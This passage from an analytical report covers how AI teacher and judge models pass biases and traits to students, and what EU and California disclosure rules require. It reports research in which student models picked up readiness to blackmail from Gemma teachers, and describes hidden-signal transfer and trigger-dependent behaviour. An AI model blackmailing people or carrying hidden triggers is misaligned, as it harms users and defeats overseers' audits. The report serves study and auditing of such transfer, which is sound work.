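A judge that prefers answers from related models may be right that they are better. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) points out that ordinary win rates can't show whether a model won because its answers were better or because the judge was biased.

One solution is to keep the answers the same and change the judge. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi families compare answers from every pair of those families, in both orders. No judge graded its own answers. The results for Qwen and Yi show why the choice of comparison matters:

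| Average support | Qwen | Yi |
|---|---|---|
| From the family's own judge, for its own family | 62.0% | 49.7% |
| From that same judge, for the other families | 46.0% | 50.1% |
| From the other judges, for this family | 54.4% | 42.1% |

Comparing the first and third rows shows that Qwen and Yi each get 7.6 points more from their own judge than from the others. The difference was 3.4 points for Llama and 8.4 for Gemma. Comparing the first two rows instead makes the Qwen judge appear biased by 16 points and the Yi judge unbiased, because every judge tended to score Qwen's answers high and Yi's low.

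A judge could still favour its relatives' answers because they share a real merit. Awuni and colleagues checked this with quality labels from two people who did not know which model had written each answer. Adjusting for these labels did not shrink the family effect, but the two people agreed on only two thirds of the items, so the labels are a rough guide to quality.

Familiarity with an answer's wording explains more of the bias. Judges assigned about twice as much probability to the words in related models' answers as to those in other families' answers. Adjusting for this cut the estimated family effect by 61%. Awuni and colleagues do not claim that familiarity causes the bias, since something else could make an answer both more predictable and better.

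Another test for self-preference uses answers known to be wrong. A judge may pick its own wrong answer only because a hard question confused it, so *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) compares how often a judge does this with how often it picks wrong answers by a similarly capable model. If a judge picked its own wrong answers 60% of the time and the other model's 55% of the time, only the 5-point difference would count as self-preference.

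*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) also found self-preference in medicine. It compared how a judge and a panel of outside judges ranked the same medical answers, and the bias remained after allowing for the order of the answers and how leniently each judge scored overall. Removing the scoring rubric did not weaken the bias. Telling judges which model wrote each answer reduced it by only about 8%, so hiding the names offers little protection.

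*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (DeShong, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) found no consistent favouritism. The researchers trained a Granite model and a Qwen model on up to 3,800 examples of feedback for dental hygiene students, all written by Claude Sonnet 5. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol then graded the two trained models on seven measures. If the Claude judge favoured models trained on Claude's writing, its scores should have risen relative to GPT's as the training set grew. This happened in 3 of 14 comparisons, while 6 clearly went the other way, and no measure showed the rise for both models. Compared with a Gemma judge, Qwen and Granite judges did not clearly favour trained models from their own families either.

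However, Claude generated all the training data, even in the smallest set, so no student had a different teacher. If Claude had favoured all of these students equally, the test would not have detected it. The result is therefore compatible with that of Li and colleagues, who compared students of different teachers.

### What reward models keep from their base models

A reward model is a judge that gives each answer a number. Developers usually build one from an existing language model, then train it on pairs of answers to give the preferred answer a higher score. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested whether the original model's preferences survive this training.

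Their method is to give the reward model a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and have it score every token in its vocabulary as the answer. In earlier work, a reward model built from Gemma scored versions of "Love" highest, while one built from Llama scored "Freedom" highest, even though the same developer had trained both on the same preference data.

Christian and colleagues repeated the test with ten leading reward models and 54 versions of the question. They used psychologists' lists of words about agency (such as "success" and "ability") and communion (such as "family" and "friendship"). The Llama reward models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma models did, while the Gemma models ranked communion words higher. The effect sizes were medium, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. The underlying language models showed the same difference in their word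 probabilities, even before chat training.

The group also trained new reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma, using identical data and settings. The gap between them narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed about the same. It took roughly 100,000 preference pairs to mitigate the difference, and even then reward models built on Qwen still differed from both the others. Two public reward models trained on more than 630,000 pairs also kept a large gap, perhaps because their training method is designed to preserve the base model's language ability.

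In theory, a student should learn these preferences. The ideal result of reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the original student *π*₀ is

*π*(*y* | *x*) ∝ *π*₀(*y* | *x*) × exp[*β* *r*(*x*, *y*)]

where *r* is the reward for answer *y* to prompt *x*, and *β* sets how strongly training follows the reward. If *β* is 1 and the reward model scores "freedom" 0.7 higher than "love", training should double the odds of "freedom" against "love". Christian and colleagues expect the bias to show up in models trained on these rewards, but they didn't train any.

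Students do acquire other preferences from their judges. *RM-Bench* (2024) found that reward models that better prioritised substance over style produced students less biased towards style. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one small Qwen base model on medical questions with GRPO, changing only the judge. Before training, 4.2% of answers reached a 4,000-character limit. After training, 16.3% did with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as the judge, and 97% did with gpt-oss-120b.

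Neither study traced the judge's preference back to its base model, so neither tested the whole path from base model to judge to student. A direct test would build two reward models, one from Llama and one from Gemma, on identical data. It would then use each to train a copy of the same student and ask both copies to name the greatest thing ever.

### When the grader is related to the training judge

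Liu, Harrington and colleagues graded their medical students with GPT-4o-mini, which had also been one of the training judges. To check whether this mattered, they had GLM-5.3-Flash, a model unrelated to any of the training judges, grade the same saved answers:

| Training judge | Score from GPT-4o-mini | Score from GLM-5.3-Flash | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 33.54 | 28.47 | −5.07 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 33.89 | 30.80 | −3.09 |
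| Qwen3 235B | 30.95 | 29.00 | −1.95 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 29.64 | 28.45 | −1.19 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 33.81 | 33.15 | −0.66 |

With GPT-4o-mini as grader, the students trained by DeepSeek and the two OpenAI judges look equally good. With GLM as grader, DeepSeek's student leads GPT-4o's by almost five points. GPT-4o's student lost the most when the grader changed, even though GPT-4o-mini had not trained it, so a family connection between the training judge and the grader may be enough to inflate a score.

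Resemblance may not explain the whole drop. In related training runs, GPT-4o-mini was much more lenient than a DeepSeek judge about answers that broke the rubric, so the students may have learned to make mistakes that OpenAI's judges overlook. GLM may also favour certain kinds of answer. Either way, part of the GPT-4o-mini score reflected how well a student suited OpenAI's judges, and that part did not fully carry over to an unrelated grader.

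Published leaderboards give only weak evidence that judges favour related models. Li and colleagues found that three Vicuna models, which learned from GPT models' answers, ranked on average 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 judges, than on LMArena, where people vote. GPT-4 itself ranked one place higher. With so few models, these differences could easily be due to chance.

Related models can also serve as a student's teacher, training judge and grader. gpt-oss-120b was both teacher and training judge for LLM-jp-4, so this would happen if another OpenAI model graded the student. None of these studies varied the three roles separately, so it's unclear whether the biases would add up.

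### Unrelated judges, panels and people

The simplest remedy is to use an unrelated grader, and GLM's scores show that this can change the conclusion. An unrelated judge may work less well during training, since *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that students did significantly worse after reinforcement learning when the reward model came from a different base than the student. Developers therefore have a practical reason to train with a related judge, which makes it more important to grade the results with another developer's model.

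A panel of judges can dilute one model family's bias if that family doesn't dominate the panel. Awuni and colleagues compared a panel that had one judge from each of the four families they studied against panels in which a judge shared a family with one of the two candidates. The winner differed between the two kinds of panel in 18.5% of comparisons.

Panels are also less independent than their size suggests. If *n* judges make errors with an average correlation of *ρ*, they are worth about

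*n* ÷ [1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*]

independent votes. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of judge and prompt to check product labels and found an average correlation of 0.36, which makes them worth only about 2.6 votes. Errors correlated at 0.53 within a family and 0.34 across families, so adding a new family helped more than adding a new prompt. The panel still beat every individual judge. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine judges were wrong on 51 items out of about 1,000, where independent errors would have produced less than one such case. A panel can't correct a mistake that all its members make.

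Simply averaging the judges' scores may not help in training. When Liu, Harrington and colleagues averaged scores from Gemini and DeepSeek, the student scored 30.7, between the results from using either judge alone. Ignoring the roughly 5% of answers on which the judges disagreed most raised this to 34.7. Their best method paired DeepSeek with GPT-4o-mini and also gave more weight to the more confident judge. Its student came first with both graders and lost only 0.9 points when GLM replaced GPT-4o-mini. They warn that their method cannot remove a bias both judges share, and that ignoring disagreements may discard answers where one judge has correctly spotted a safety problem.

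Human labels can expose a shared bias and help correct it. Li and colleagues collected human-labelled pairs that included answers by GPT-4's students, then measured how much more often the judge's mistakes favoured one side than the other. The difference was 17.8 points. Telling the judge to be impartial did not reduce it (18.3 points), but estimating the bias from similar labelled examples and correcting for it cut it to 7.3. The correction needs enough human labels for each kind of question, and people disagree most on the subjective questions where related judges are least reliable.

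## What the cases have in common, and which facts a disclosure would have to contain

In preference leakage, a model's influence reached the student's grade as well as its training. That makes seven cases in which one model's habits or tastes affected another model or its results:

| Case | The other model's job | Shared base model needed? | Trait visible in the data? | Did filtering work? | Did changing the teacher or judge work? | Size of the effect | Closeness to real training |
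|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal preferences through number lists | Wrote the lists | Nearly always | No | No | Yes, with a teacher from another base | Cat answers rose from 2% to 68% | Low |
| Gemini's date confusion and blackmail | Wrote SFT answers | No | Partly | No | Yes | Both traits came and went with the teacher | High, but only 10,000 answers |
| Low mood, blackmail and censorship across families | Wrote SFT answers | No | Barely | No | Mostly, where tested | Blackmail rose from 5% to 26% | Medium (realistic prompts, LoRA) |
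| OpenAI's goblins | Wrote SFT data, after a reward had favoured the words | Not tested | Yes | Not reported | Not reported | "Goblin" rose 175% after one release | Real training |
| Animal preferences through labels | Ranked the student's lists | Not tested | No | Not tested | Not tested | Gap of 13 points for cats and lions, 1 for pandas | Low |
| Animal preferences through scores | Scored the student's lists | Apparently | Almost never | No | Yes, no transfer detected | Odds of one name over another differed by 7% | Standard method, artificial data |
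| Preference leakage | Wrote SFT answers, then graded the students | No, but judge and teacher must be related | As style | Partly, by rewriting the answers | Yes, with a less related judge | One student won 55% or 37%, depending on the judge | High for grading |

The effect sizes are in different units, so we cannot use them to rank the dangers. Researchers also chose favourable conditions. Magistrali and colleagues, for example, picked cats, lions and pandas because the judge model already measurably preferred them. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports that number lists from a prompted teacher passed on a meaningful preference in only one of four models. The most dramatic figure in the table, the rise in cat answers, comes from a setting unlike commercial training, and small changes to that setting can remove the effect.

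Deleting suspect data did not clearly work in any of these cases. Changing the model usually worked where researchers tried it, but the replacement has to be built on a different base model to stop a hidden signal, and has to behave better to stop an ordinary habit.

### Hidden signals need closely matched models

In the three cases where the data means nothing to a reader, preferences passed between copies of the same model. They almost disappeared between different models, though nobody has tested different models with the labels.

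A family name is too coarse to show whether two models match in the way these signals need. Preferences barely passed between Qwen2.5 models of different sizes, or from the larger judges that Kim and Choi took from the student's own family. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct and OLMo-3-7B-Think share a base model as well as a family name. Blank and colleagues found that steering these two towards a trait improved their predictions of biased text in every pairing, number lists included.

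On-policy distillation can pass on a trait even between different models, but what crossed in these tests was mostly a preference that anyone inspecting the teacher's probabilities could have seen. Tang and colleagues used it to pass on a fondness for bears in 26 of 30 pairings of different models, some of them between Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. In 13 of the 30, the unrelated teacher had more influence than a teacher made from the student's own base model. The teacher's probabilities covered the names of animals, though. In a related test that left those names out, transfer from a small Pythia model to a larger one almost vanished, while some transfer between copies survived.

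Aden-Ali and colleagues used preference data selected from real conversations to pass hidden traits between model families, which is hard to explain if the teacher and student must be closely matched. That requirement seems to apply mainly to data without meaning, and it would be unwise to rely on a mismatch to prevent transfer through prose.

### Ordinary habits cross between families

The other four cases involve ordinary prose, and in them it mattered much less whether teacher and student shared a base model. In three, students picked up habits from teachers built on different base models, and OpenAI's goblins could probably have spread that way too.

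The teacher's behaviour predicted these traits better than its origin did. In *Open distillation of hereditary traits*, Conmy picked the replacement teacher for its low rate of blackmail, not for its base model. Google DeepMind notes that generated training data can also pass on behaviour a developer wants. Once reinforcement learning has produced that behaviour in one model, passing it on to later models is easier.

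The teacher's behaviour is still an imperfect guide to what its students will learn. Only one of three students picked up Gemma's readiness to blackmail. Teachers that score the same on a test may also affect their students differently, depending on the teachers' own training data. Tang and colleagues found this with bear-loving teachers trained on invented documents. Moving the statements about bears from the end of each document to the start left the teachers about as fond of bears, but their students learned much less of the preference. Writing the statements in the first person made the teachers fonder of bears but their students less fond of them.

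### Seven facts worth recording

**The exact model and version** matter for both kinds of trait. Gemma 3 27B passed on low mood and Gemma 4 31B passed on blackmail, so an auditor who knew only that the model was "Gemma" would not know which test to run. Labels can also be wrong. Tang and colleagues found that several public Pythia models released as having different starting weights did not start from different random seeds, and they had to retrain two models to make the comparison. A cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file, would at least let an auditor confirm that two files contain the same weights.

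**The base model** matters for hidden signals, so the record needs to include the student's base as well as the teacher's. Using coverage, which he computed with access to the weights, Madl predicted which trait would pass from each of six teachers, and all six predictions were correct. The record also needs to include the checkpoint. In Tang and colleagues' on-policy tests, teachers built from a very early Pythia checkpoint passed their preference to students built from later ones, but very little passed in the other direction.

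A model's job in producing the training data affects how much it can pass on. Preference leakage, for example, was much weaker when the teachers chose between answers instead of writing them. A developer should list each job separately and state whether the student saw the teacher's text, a label, a score or a full set of probabilities.

A disclosure has to give both **the share and kind of data** each teacher wrote. In the blackmail experiment, role-play prompts made up only 4% of the data, but the student's blackmail mostly disappeared when Qwen answered them and Gemma answered the rest. An entry stating only that Gemma wrote 96% of the answers and Qwen wrote 4% would suggest a trivial change, so it also needs to say that Qwen answered the role-play prompts.

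**The system prompt or persona** can matter more than the model's name. The teacher in the number-list experiments was an ordinary copy of Qwen with a sentence about cats in its prompt. A record naming "Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct" would be accurate but omit the source of the trait. OpenAI's Nerdy prompt is a commercial example. The exact wording can matter too. In one of Kim and Choi's experiments, students tended to move away from the judge's animal, but this tendency did not persist when the researchers worded the same preference in either of two other ways.

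A disclosure should cover filters, even though they add no text to the training data. Deleting Gemini's answers about dates had the opposite result from replacing them, so a developer should record what it removed, which model or rule chose what to remove, and whether another model then answered the same prompts.

**The judge used for evaluation** affects how much to trust the developer's own results, because a student's score can fall when an unrelated model grades the same answers.

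Each entry should also link to the teacher's own record, where one exists, because preference leakage barely weakened over an extra generation of models.

### One invented model, disclosed three ways

Suppose a company releases a chatbot called Heron 2 and says only, "We used synthetic data." That would be true of almost any current chatbot, so an auditor couldn't learn from it which traits to expect.

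The disclosure could add that the data came from "a model of our own", but that model might be a copy of Heron 2's base, which could pass on hidden signals, or a sibling of another size with unrelated weights, which probably could not. An outsider would also need to know which model the teacher was to test it for habits.

A full entry would first identify Heron 2's own base, say the final checkpoint of Heron-2-base, and then list the other models:

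| Job | Model and version | Its base model | Data | Prompt and other details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote SFT answers | Plover 4, March 2026, from another company | Undisclosed | 1.2 million answers on mathematics and code (60% of SFT data) | No system prompt |
| Wrote SFT answers | Heron Tutor, build 12, never released | Heron-2-base, final checkpoint | 600,000 everyday conversations (30%) | "Cheerful tutor" persona, full text attached |
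| Filtered SFT answers | Plover 4 Mini, March 2026 | Undisclosed | Removed 15% of the original answers | Deleted those rated below 4 out of 5 for accuracy, without replacing them |
| Scored answers in reinforcement learning | Heron Tutor, build 12 | Heron-2-base, final checkpoint | Eight answers to each of 50,000 prompts | Scoring instructions attached |
| Graded the finished model | Plover 4, March 2026 | Undisclosed | 500 chat questions | Compared pairs of answers in both orders |

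People wrote the remaining 10% of the SFT answers. The entry fits on one page and includes no training examples, but an auditor can learn from it that Heron Tutor has the student's exact base model and did two jobs, that the everyday conversations were written in a playful persona, and that Plover 4 graded a student it had helped to teach. Heron's developer may be unable to name the undisclosed base models.

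### What the European Union makes public

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of each model's training content by the time the model goes on the EU market. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content*, published on 24 July 2025, sets out what the summary must contain. The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, including open-weight ones.

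The template's section on synthetic data covers training on another model's outputs, including distillation and AI feedback in reinforcement learning. The developer must name any general-purpose models on the market that generated the data, and link to their summaries where available. For other models, including its own unreleased ones, it must provide "information", such as a general description of their training data where rightsholders or others need it to exercise their legal rights. The template doesn't require the developer to name an unreleased model or its base.

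Hidden signals are most likely to come from internal specialist models trained from the student's own checkpoint, because they share its base. Outsiders can't test these models, yet the public summary may describe them only in general terms.

The section also omits models used as filters, because it excludes those that "clean or enrich data". Public datasets go in a different part of the template, even if another model generated them, and the developer must identify one only if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of its type used in training. For a model trained on 5 trillion tokens of public text, the threshold is 150 billion tokens, while the entire SFT mixture for LLM-jp-4 had 5.4 billion. A downloaded set of a teacher's answers could therefore shape the student's behaviour and still need only a general description.

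The template does not require the exact mix of data either. Providers report the amount of text data as one of three size ranges, and the middle one runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. The European Commission says these limits balance disclosure against the protection of trade secrets. It designed the summary largely to help copyright holders and others exercise their rights, although it also mentions research into a model's risks and the value to competition of knowing about distillation.

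Links between summaries could eventually let an outsider trace a teacher's own teachers. For now, the teacher's summary will often be missing, because developers have until 2 August 2027 to publish summaries for models that were on the market before August 2025. DeepSeek R1 and QwQ-32B, two of Olmo 3's teachers, both came out before August 2025. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Office has been able to enforce the rules with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

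### What only regulators can see

The EU's voluntary code of practice for these developers includes a more detailed *Model Documentation Form*. In one field, with a recommended length of 300 words, developers describe the "models and methods used to generate synthetic data" and how they annotated their data. Only the AI Office and national regulators may see the answer, and only after the AI Office requests it for a stated purpose. They are then bound by confidentiality rules.

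Companies that build products on the model receive less information. The developer must tell them whether it used synthetic data and describe in general terms how it processed its data, which could include filtering. It doesn't have to give them the names of the models or the account of its training process. The form also has a field for a secure hash of the finished model, which only regulators receive, but no field for hashes of its teachers.

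Regulators can ask for more than the form covers. Companies that sign the code must also supply any additional information the AI Office needs for its tasks, according to the text of the *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* in AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies. The office could presumably ask for a persona's prompt or a teacher's base model, if someone there knew that these mattered.

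### What California makes public

California's law requires much less disclosure about teachers. AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024) gives the text, enacted on 28 September 2024. Developers had to post documentation on their websites by 1 January 2026, and must do so again before each new release or substantial modification. They must state whether they used synthetic data and may explain its purpose, but they don't have to name the models that generated it.

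Even that answer may be unreliable. The law defines synthetic data generation as using "seed data" to create artificial data that shares some of the seed data's statistical characteristics. That definition fits a program that produces imitation customer records better than a chatbot answering questions. A developer might argue that a teacher's answers don't resemble the prompts, so they fall outside the definition.

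Legislators also weakened the part of the bill on filters. An earlier version, as described in a California Senate Judiciary Committee analysis, required developers to describe any cleaning or modification of the data. The final law requires them to state whether they did any, and for what purpose.

Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reported on 5 March that a court had refused to suspend the law while the case continued. *xAI v. Bonta*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, said an appeal was still ahead.

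Set against the seven facts, the three texts compare as follows:

| Fact | EU summary (public) | EU documentation form (regulators, on request) | California (public) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact model and version | Names of marketed models only | Models that generated synthetic data | No |
| Base model | The student's, if already on the market | The student's, if already on the market | No |
| Job done | Not separately | Partly, under "methods" | No |
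| Share and kind of data | Very broad totals and general types | More precise totals, no breakdown by teacher | General ranges and types |
| System prompt or persona | No | Possibly, under "methods" | No |
| Filters | Only measures against illegal content | General description | Whether the developer cleaned the data, and why |
| Judge used for evaluation | No | No | No |

For Heron 2, the EU summary would name Plover 4 as a source of synthetic data and describe Heron Tutor, possibly without naming it. It would not have to mention the persona, the shared checkpoint, the filter or the fact that Plover 4 also graded the result. The Californian page could cover all five rows of Heron's table by stating that the company used synthetic data and cleaned its data to improve accuracy.

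## What an auditor can do with the names, and where names are not enough

Suppose Heron 2's developer publishes its full entry, although none of these laws requires it. An auditor can then look up what others have found in Plover 4, run more tests on it if needed, and check Heron 2 for the same traits. This would have worked on the Nemotron student in Conmy's experiment. Gemma 4 31B blackmails in nearly every run of the scenario, so anyone who knew that Gemma had taught Nemotron would have had an obvious test to try first.

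The entry also shows that Plover 4 graded Heron 2 after writing 60% of its SFT answers. The auditor should have an unrelated model regrade a sample, because there is no standard amount to subtract from a related judge's scores. When an unrelated grader replaced GPT-4o-mini on the medical student models that Liu, Harrington and colleagues trained, scores fell by 2.4 points on average, but the falls ranged from 0.7 to 5.1. Subtracting 2.4 from every score would have left one model 2.7 points above its new grade and another 1.7 below. An auditor who can't arrange regrading should at least ignore small leads in a related judge's scores.

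A lineage record stays useful after a model's release. If researchers discovered an unwanted trait in gpt-oss-120b, anyone could see that LLM-jp-4 needed rechecking, because its developers disclosed that gpt-oss-120b was used in nearly every stage of its training. A search for models trained with gpt-oss-120b would also find the small Llama model in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, which learned from gpt-oss-120b's scores.

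An auditor with limited time should start with LLM-jp-4, because a model that writes training text can pass on far more than one that only scores answers. If the fault left no trace in the text, the auditor should start with students built on gpt-oss-120b's own base. The next models to check are any that LLM-jp-4 has taught. Some of these models will turn out not to have the fault, just as Conmy tested Gemma's Qwen student for blackmail and found none.

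### Testing five traits instead of two hundred

Knowing the teacher can also save a great deal of testing. Conmy's Nemotron student blackmailed in about 26% of runs, compared with 5% before training. Suppose an auditor has a model from before and after training, and wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise of that size in any one trait. The more traits the auditor tests, the likelier it is that one of them will seem to have risen by luck. A common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the accepted risk of a false alarm (here 5%) by the number of traits. For each trait, the auditor then needs this many answers from each version of the model:

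*n* = [*a* × √(2*m*(1 − *m*)) + *b* × √(*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*))]² ÷ (*q* − *p*)²

Here *p* is 0.05, *q* is 0.26 and their average, *m*, is 0.155, so the two square roots are about 0.512 and 0.490. The 80% chance of detection sets *b* at 0.842. The value of *a* depends on the false alarm rate allowed for each test. It is 3.662 for 200 traits, where the limit is 0.025%, and 2.576 for five traits, where the limit is 1%.

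| Traits tested | Answers per trait, per version | Total answers per version |
|---|---|---|
| 200 possible traits | 119 | 23,800 |
| 5 traits known in the teacher | 68 | 340 |

The two versions together would have to produce 47,600 answers for the long list and 680 for the short one. Most of the saving comes from testing five traits instead of 200, and the rest from the less strict correction. Detecting weaker effects takes far more answers. To detect a rise from 5% to 10%, each version would have to produce 3,235 answers for five traits and 224,800 for 200.

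All of this assumes that the trait is on the short list. If there is only a 50% chance that it is, the chance of finding it falls from 80% to 40%, and more answers cannot raise it above 50%. A list copied from the teacher can also be slightly wrong for the student. Zhao and Zhong's teacher favoured vermilion, for example, but its student learned to favour red.

An auditor also needs the right test for each trait. Nemotron's blackmail appeared almost entirely in the version of the scenario with a conflict of goals, and 68 runs of the other version would probably have produced no blackmail.

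An auditor who can test all 200 traits can start with the five most likely. If the auditor splits the accepted 5% risk equally between this group of five and the other 195, the five need 78 answers each and the others need 128 each. The total is 25,350 answers per version, about 7% more than treating all 200 traits alike, but the auditor has results for the five most likely traits after the first 390 answers.

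### Objections to relying on names

An auditor can test a named teacher, and the findings then help with every model it has taught. If someone discovers one of the teacher's habits later, the name also makes it possible to find those models. But when a student is first released, the name will often be of little use because nobody yet knows the teacher's habits. Google DeepMind reported Gemini's date confusion only in June 2026, for example, so before then an outside auditor had no report to look up.

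Heron Tutor is a harder case, because outsiders can't test an unreleased model. But if they have its name, a regulator knows which model to ask for, and outsiders can identify other models trained with the same teacher. If Heron 2 turned out to have a fault and Heron 3 listed the same build of Heron Tutor, Heron 3 would need to be tested for that fault too. To learn more about the teacher itself, outsiders depend on the developer, which could publish its own test results for Heron Tutor or let auditors send prompts to it.

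A list of teachers also can't be complete, because base models train on web text, and chatbots wrote a great deal of it. But the teachers a developer chooses still matter. In Google DeepMind's experiment, blackmail and date confusion appeared or disappeared depending on the teacher's answers, even though the base model had trained on the same web text each time. A disclosure could reasonably cover only text that the developer generated or deliberately collected from models, and state that it excludes ordinary web pages.

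Some developers will object that naming their teachers reveals trade secrets, because a good combination may have taken months of costly experiments to find and competitors could copy it. This objection is weak for models already on the market, which developers must name in the EU's public summary anyway. The Allen Institute, NVIDIA and the LLM-jp developers named their teachers in technical reports. For an unreleased model, a code name that stays the same across disclosures would be enough for tracing and need not reveal the model's size or purpose. A developer that broke a competitor's terms of use to get its training data has another reason to withhold the names, but it deserves less sympathy.

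The names of the teacher and judge help an auditor with traits that the standard tests leave out, and possibly with behaviour that tests of the student can't find. But an auditor who already runs a blackmail test on every model learns little from hearing that Gemma taught one of them.

Madl has turned his word scan into a public tool, distill-lint, and warns that a clean result is no evidence about behaviour that depends on a hidden trigger. Knowing the teacher's name would not reveal the trigger either. The trigger would probably be no easier to find in the teacher than in the student, unless the teacher's own training data or system prompt revealed it.

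A lineage that looks clean may also reassure people too much. Long and Paulo's elephant-loving student, for example, had no teacher to list. Even a good list supports only modest confidence. Suppose one model in ten has a harmful trait, and the teacher's known traits include it half the time. After a clean result on the five-trait test, the chance that the model has a harmful trait falls from 10% to about 6.6%. A clean result on all 200 traits would lower it to about 2.3%, if the long list is certain to include the trait. Auditors should therefore use a lineage to add tests, not to skip tests they would otherwise run.

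### Public names and confidential access

Developers can show a reviewer facts that they won't publish. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models, has done this kind of review for Anthropic, the developer of Claude. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) assessed an internal version of a report that Anthropic had published with passages removed. Examples missing from the public version led the reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

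*Risk Report* (Anthropic, 2026) argues, as one step in its case, that the particular training processes behind Anthropic's models are "somewhat unlikely" to have produced misalignment that nobody has noticed. A reviewer assessing that claim would want to know which models wrote and judged the training data.

Confidential access has weaknesses. Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part of the review. It did neither, and METR says its conclusions stayed the same after Anthropic's feedback. However, a less secure reviewer might soften a finding to avoid a veto.

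Anthropic removed much more from METR's next review. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company shared extensive private data and then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR had secured the right to say that material was redacted and whether its findings depended on it, so readers know what kind of evidence is missing but have to trust METR's reading of it.

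Private access can also reveal how confident a developer really is. Anthropic's public report stated that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below 2 and added that the company might plausibly have passed 2. METR's reviewers agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). A public statement about training data could lose the same kind of detail. For example, a developer might fairly summarise a private paragraph full of doubts as "We found no sign that the teacher's persona affected the student".

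A reviewer can also ask follow-up questions, which no published form allows. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, it saw five passages that the public version left out and got answers to more than two dozen questions. A reviewer of Heron 2 could ask whether Heron Tutor's persona was active for all 600,000 conversations, or what the filter had removed.

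But a confidential reviewer can't do everything that public names make possible. If METR learned in confidence that a company's teacher had a fault, it might not be free to warn other companies whose models had learned from the same teacher. People who run leaderboards also need to know a model's teachers to choose an unrelated judge, and there are far too many of these people for each to sign a confidentiality agreement.

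Developers could sensibly publish the names of released models, the jobs they did and the code names of unreleased ones. Reviewers and regulators would also see the personas, the exact data mix and the unreleased teachers themselves. The reviewer could publish short findings that reveal little confidential detail, such as "an unreleased model with the student's own base wrote 30% of the SFT answers".

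### Teachers that developers do not declare

Both arrangements depend on the developer's honesty. In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of using teachers they had no right to use (*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, 2026). The agencies allege that these six Chinese companies broke the American developers' terms of use by extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. They also allege that the companies used a grey market of proxies and spread their requests over many providers to avoid detection.

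American developers had made similar complaints in February, according to Lawfare. Anthropic said Chinese laboratories had generated 16 million exchanges with Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and Google described an attack on Gemini that used 100,000 queries.

If the agencies are right, an honest record can still omit some of a model's ancestors. The Allen Institute correctly named DeepSeek R1 as one of Olmo 3's teachers. The agencies allege that American models taught R1, but the Allen Institute had no way to confirm this. They also say Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi-K3. Anyone training a student on Kimi-K3's answers might then want to test the student for Claude's habits as well as Kimi's.

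The accusation would make a poor lineage record, however. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek used for R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September, so either the dates or the names are wrong. DeepSeek had released R1 in January 2025, though it later updated both R1 and V3. Some entries, such as "Claude Opus" for Alibaba, don't identify a version. The lists include the skills the companies wanted to copy, but not how much of each student's training data came from each teacher. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that neither the agencies' accusations nor Anthropic's separate figures measure how much China's AI sector as a whole relies on distillation.

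DeepSeek had already denied part of this in 2025, when it told the reviewers of its *Nature* paper that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples written by OpenAI's models, though its base model had trained on web pages and would have absorbed any AI-written text they contained. The agencies call distillation a legitimate and useful technique, but object to the scale and the means of access. A large number of queries doesn't prove that the answers became training data, since developers also query competitors' models to compare them with their own. It would be odd to use thousands of fraudulent accounts for such comparisons, but an auditor would still need evidence from the student model to know what it had learned.

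The agencies advise American companies to subtly alter the answers they send to suspected distillers, to make those answers less useful as training data. This could also make undeclared teachers harder to study, because a student trained on altered answers might acquire habits that the teacher doesn't show to ordinary users. An auditor who identified the teacher and tested it through a normal account would then test for the wrong traits.

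### Identifying a teacher from its student

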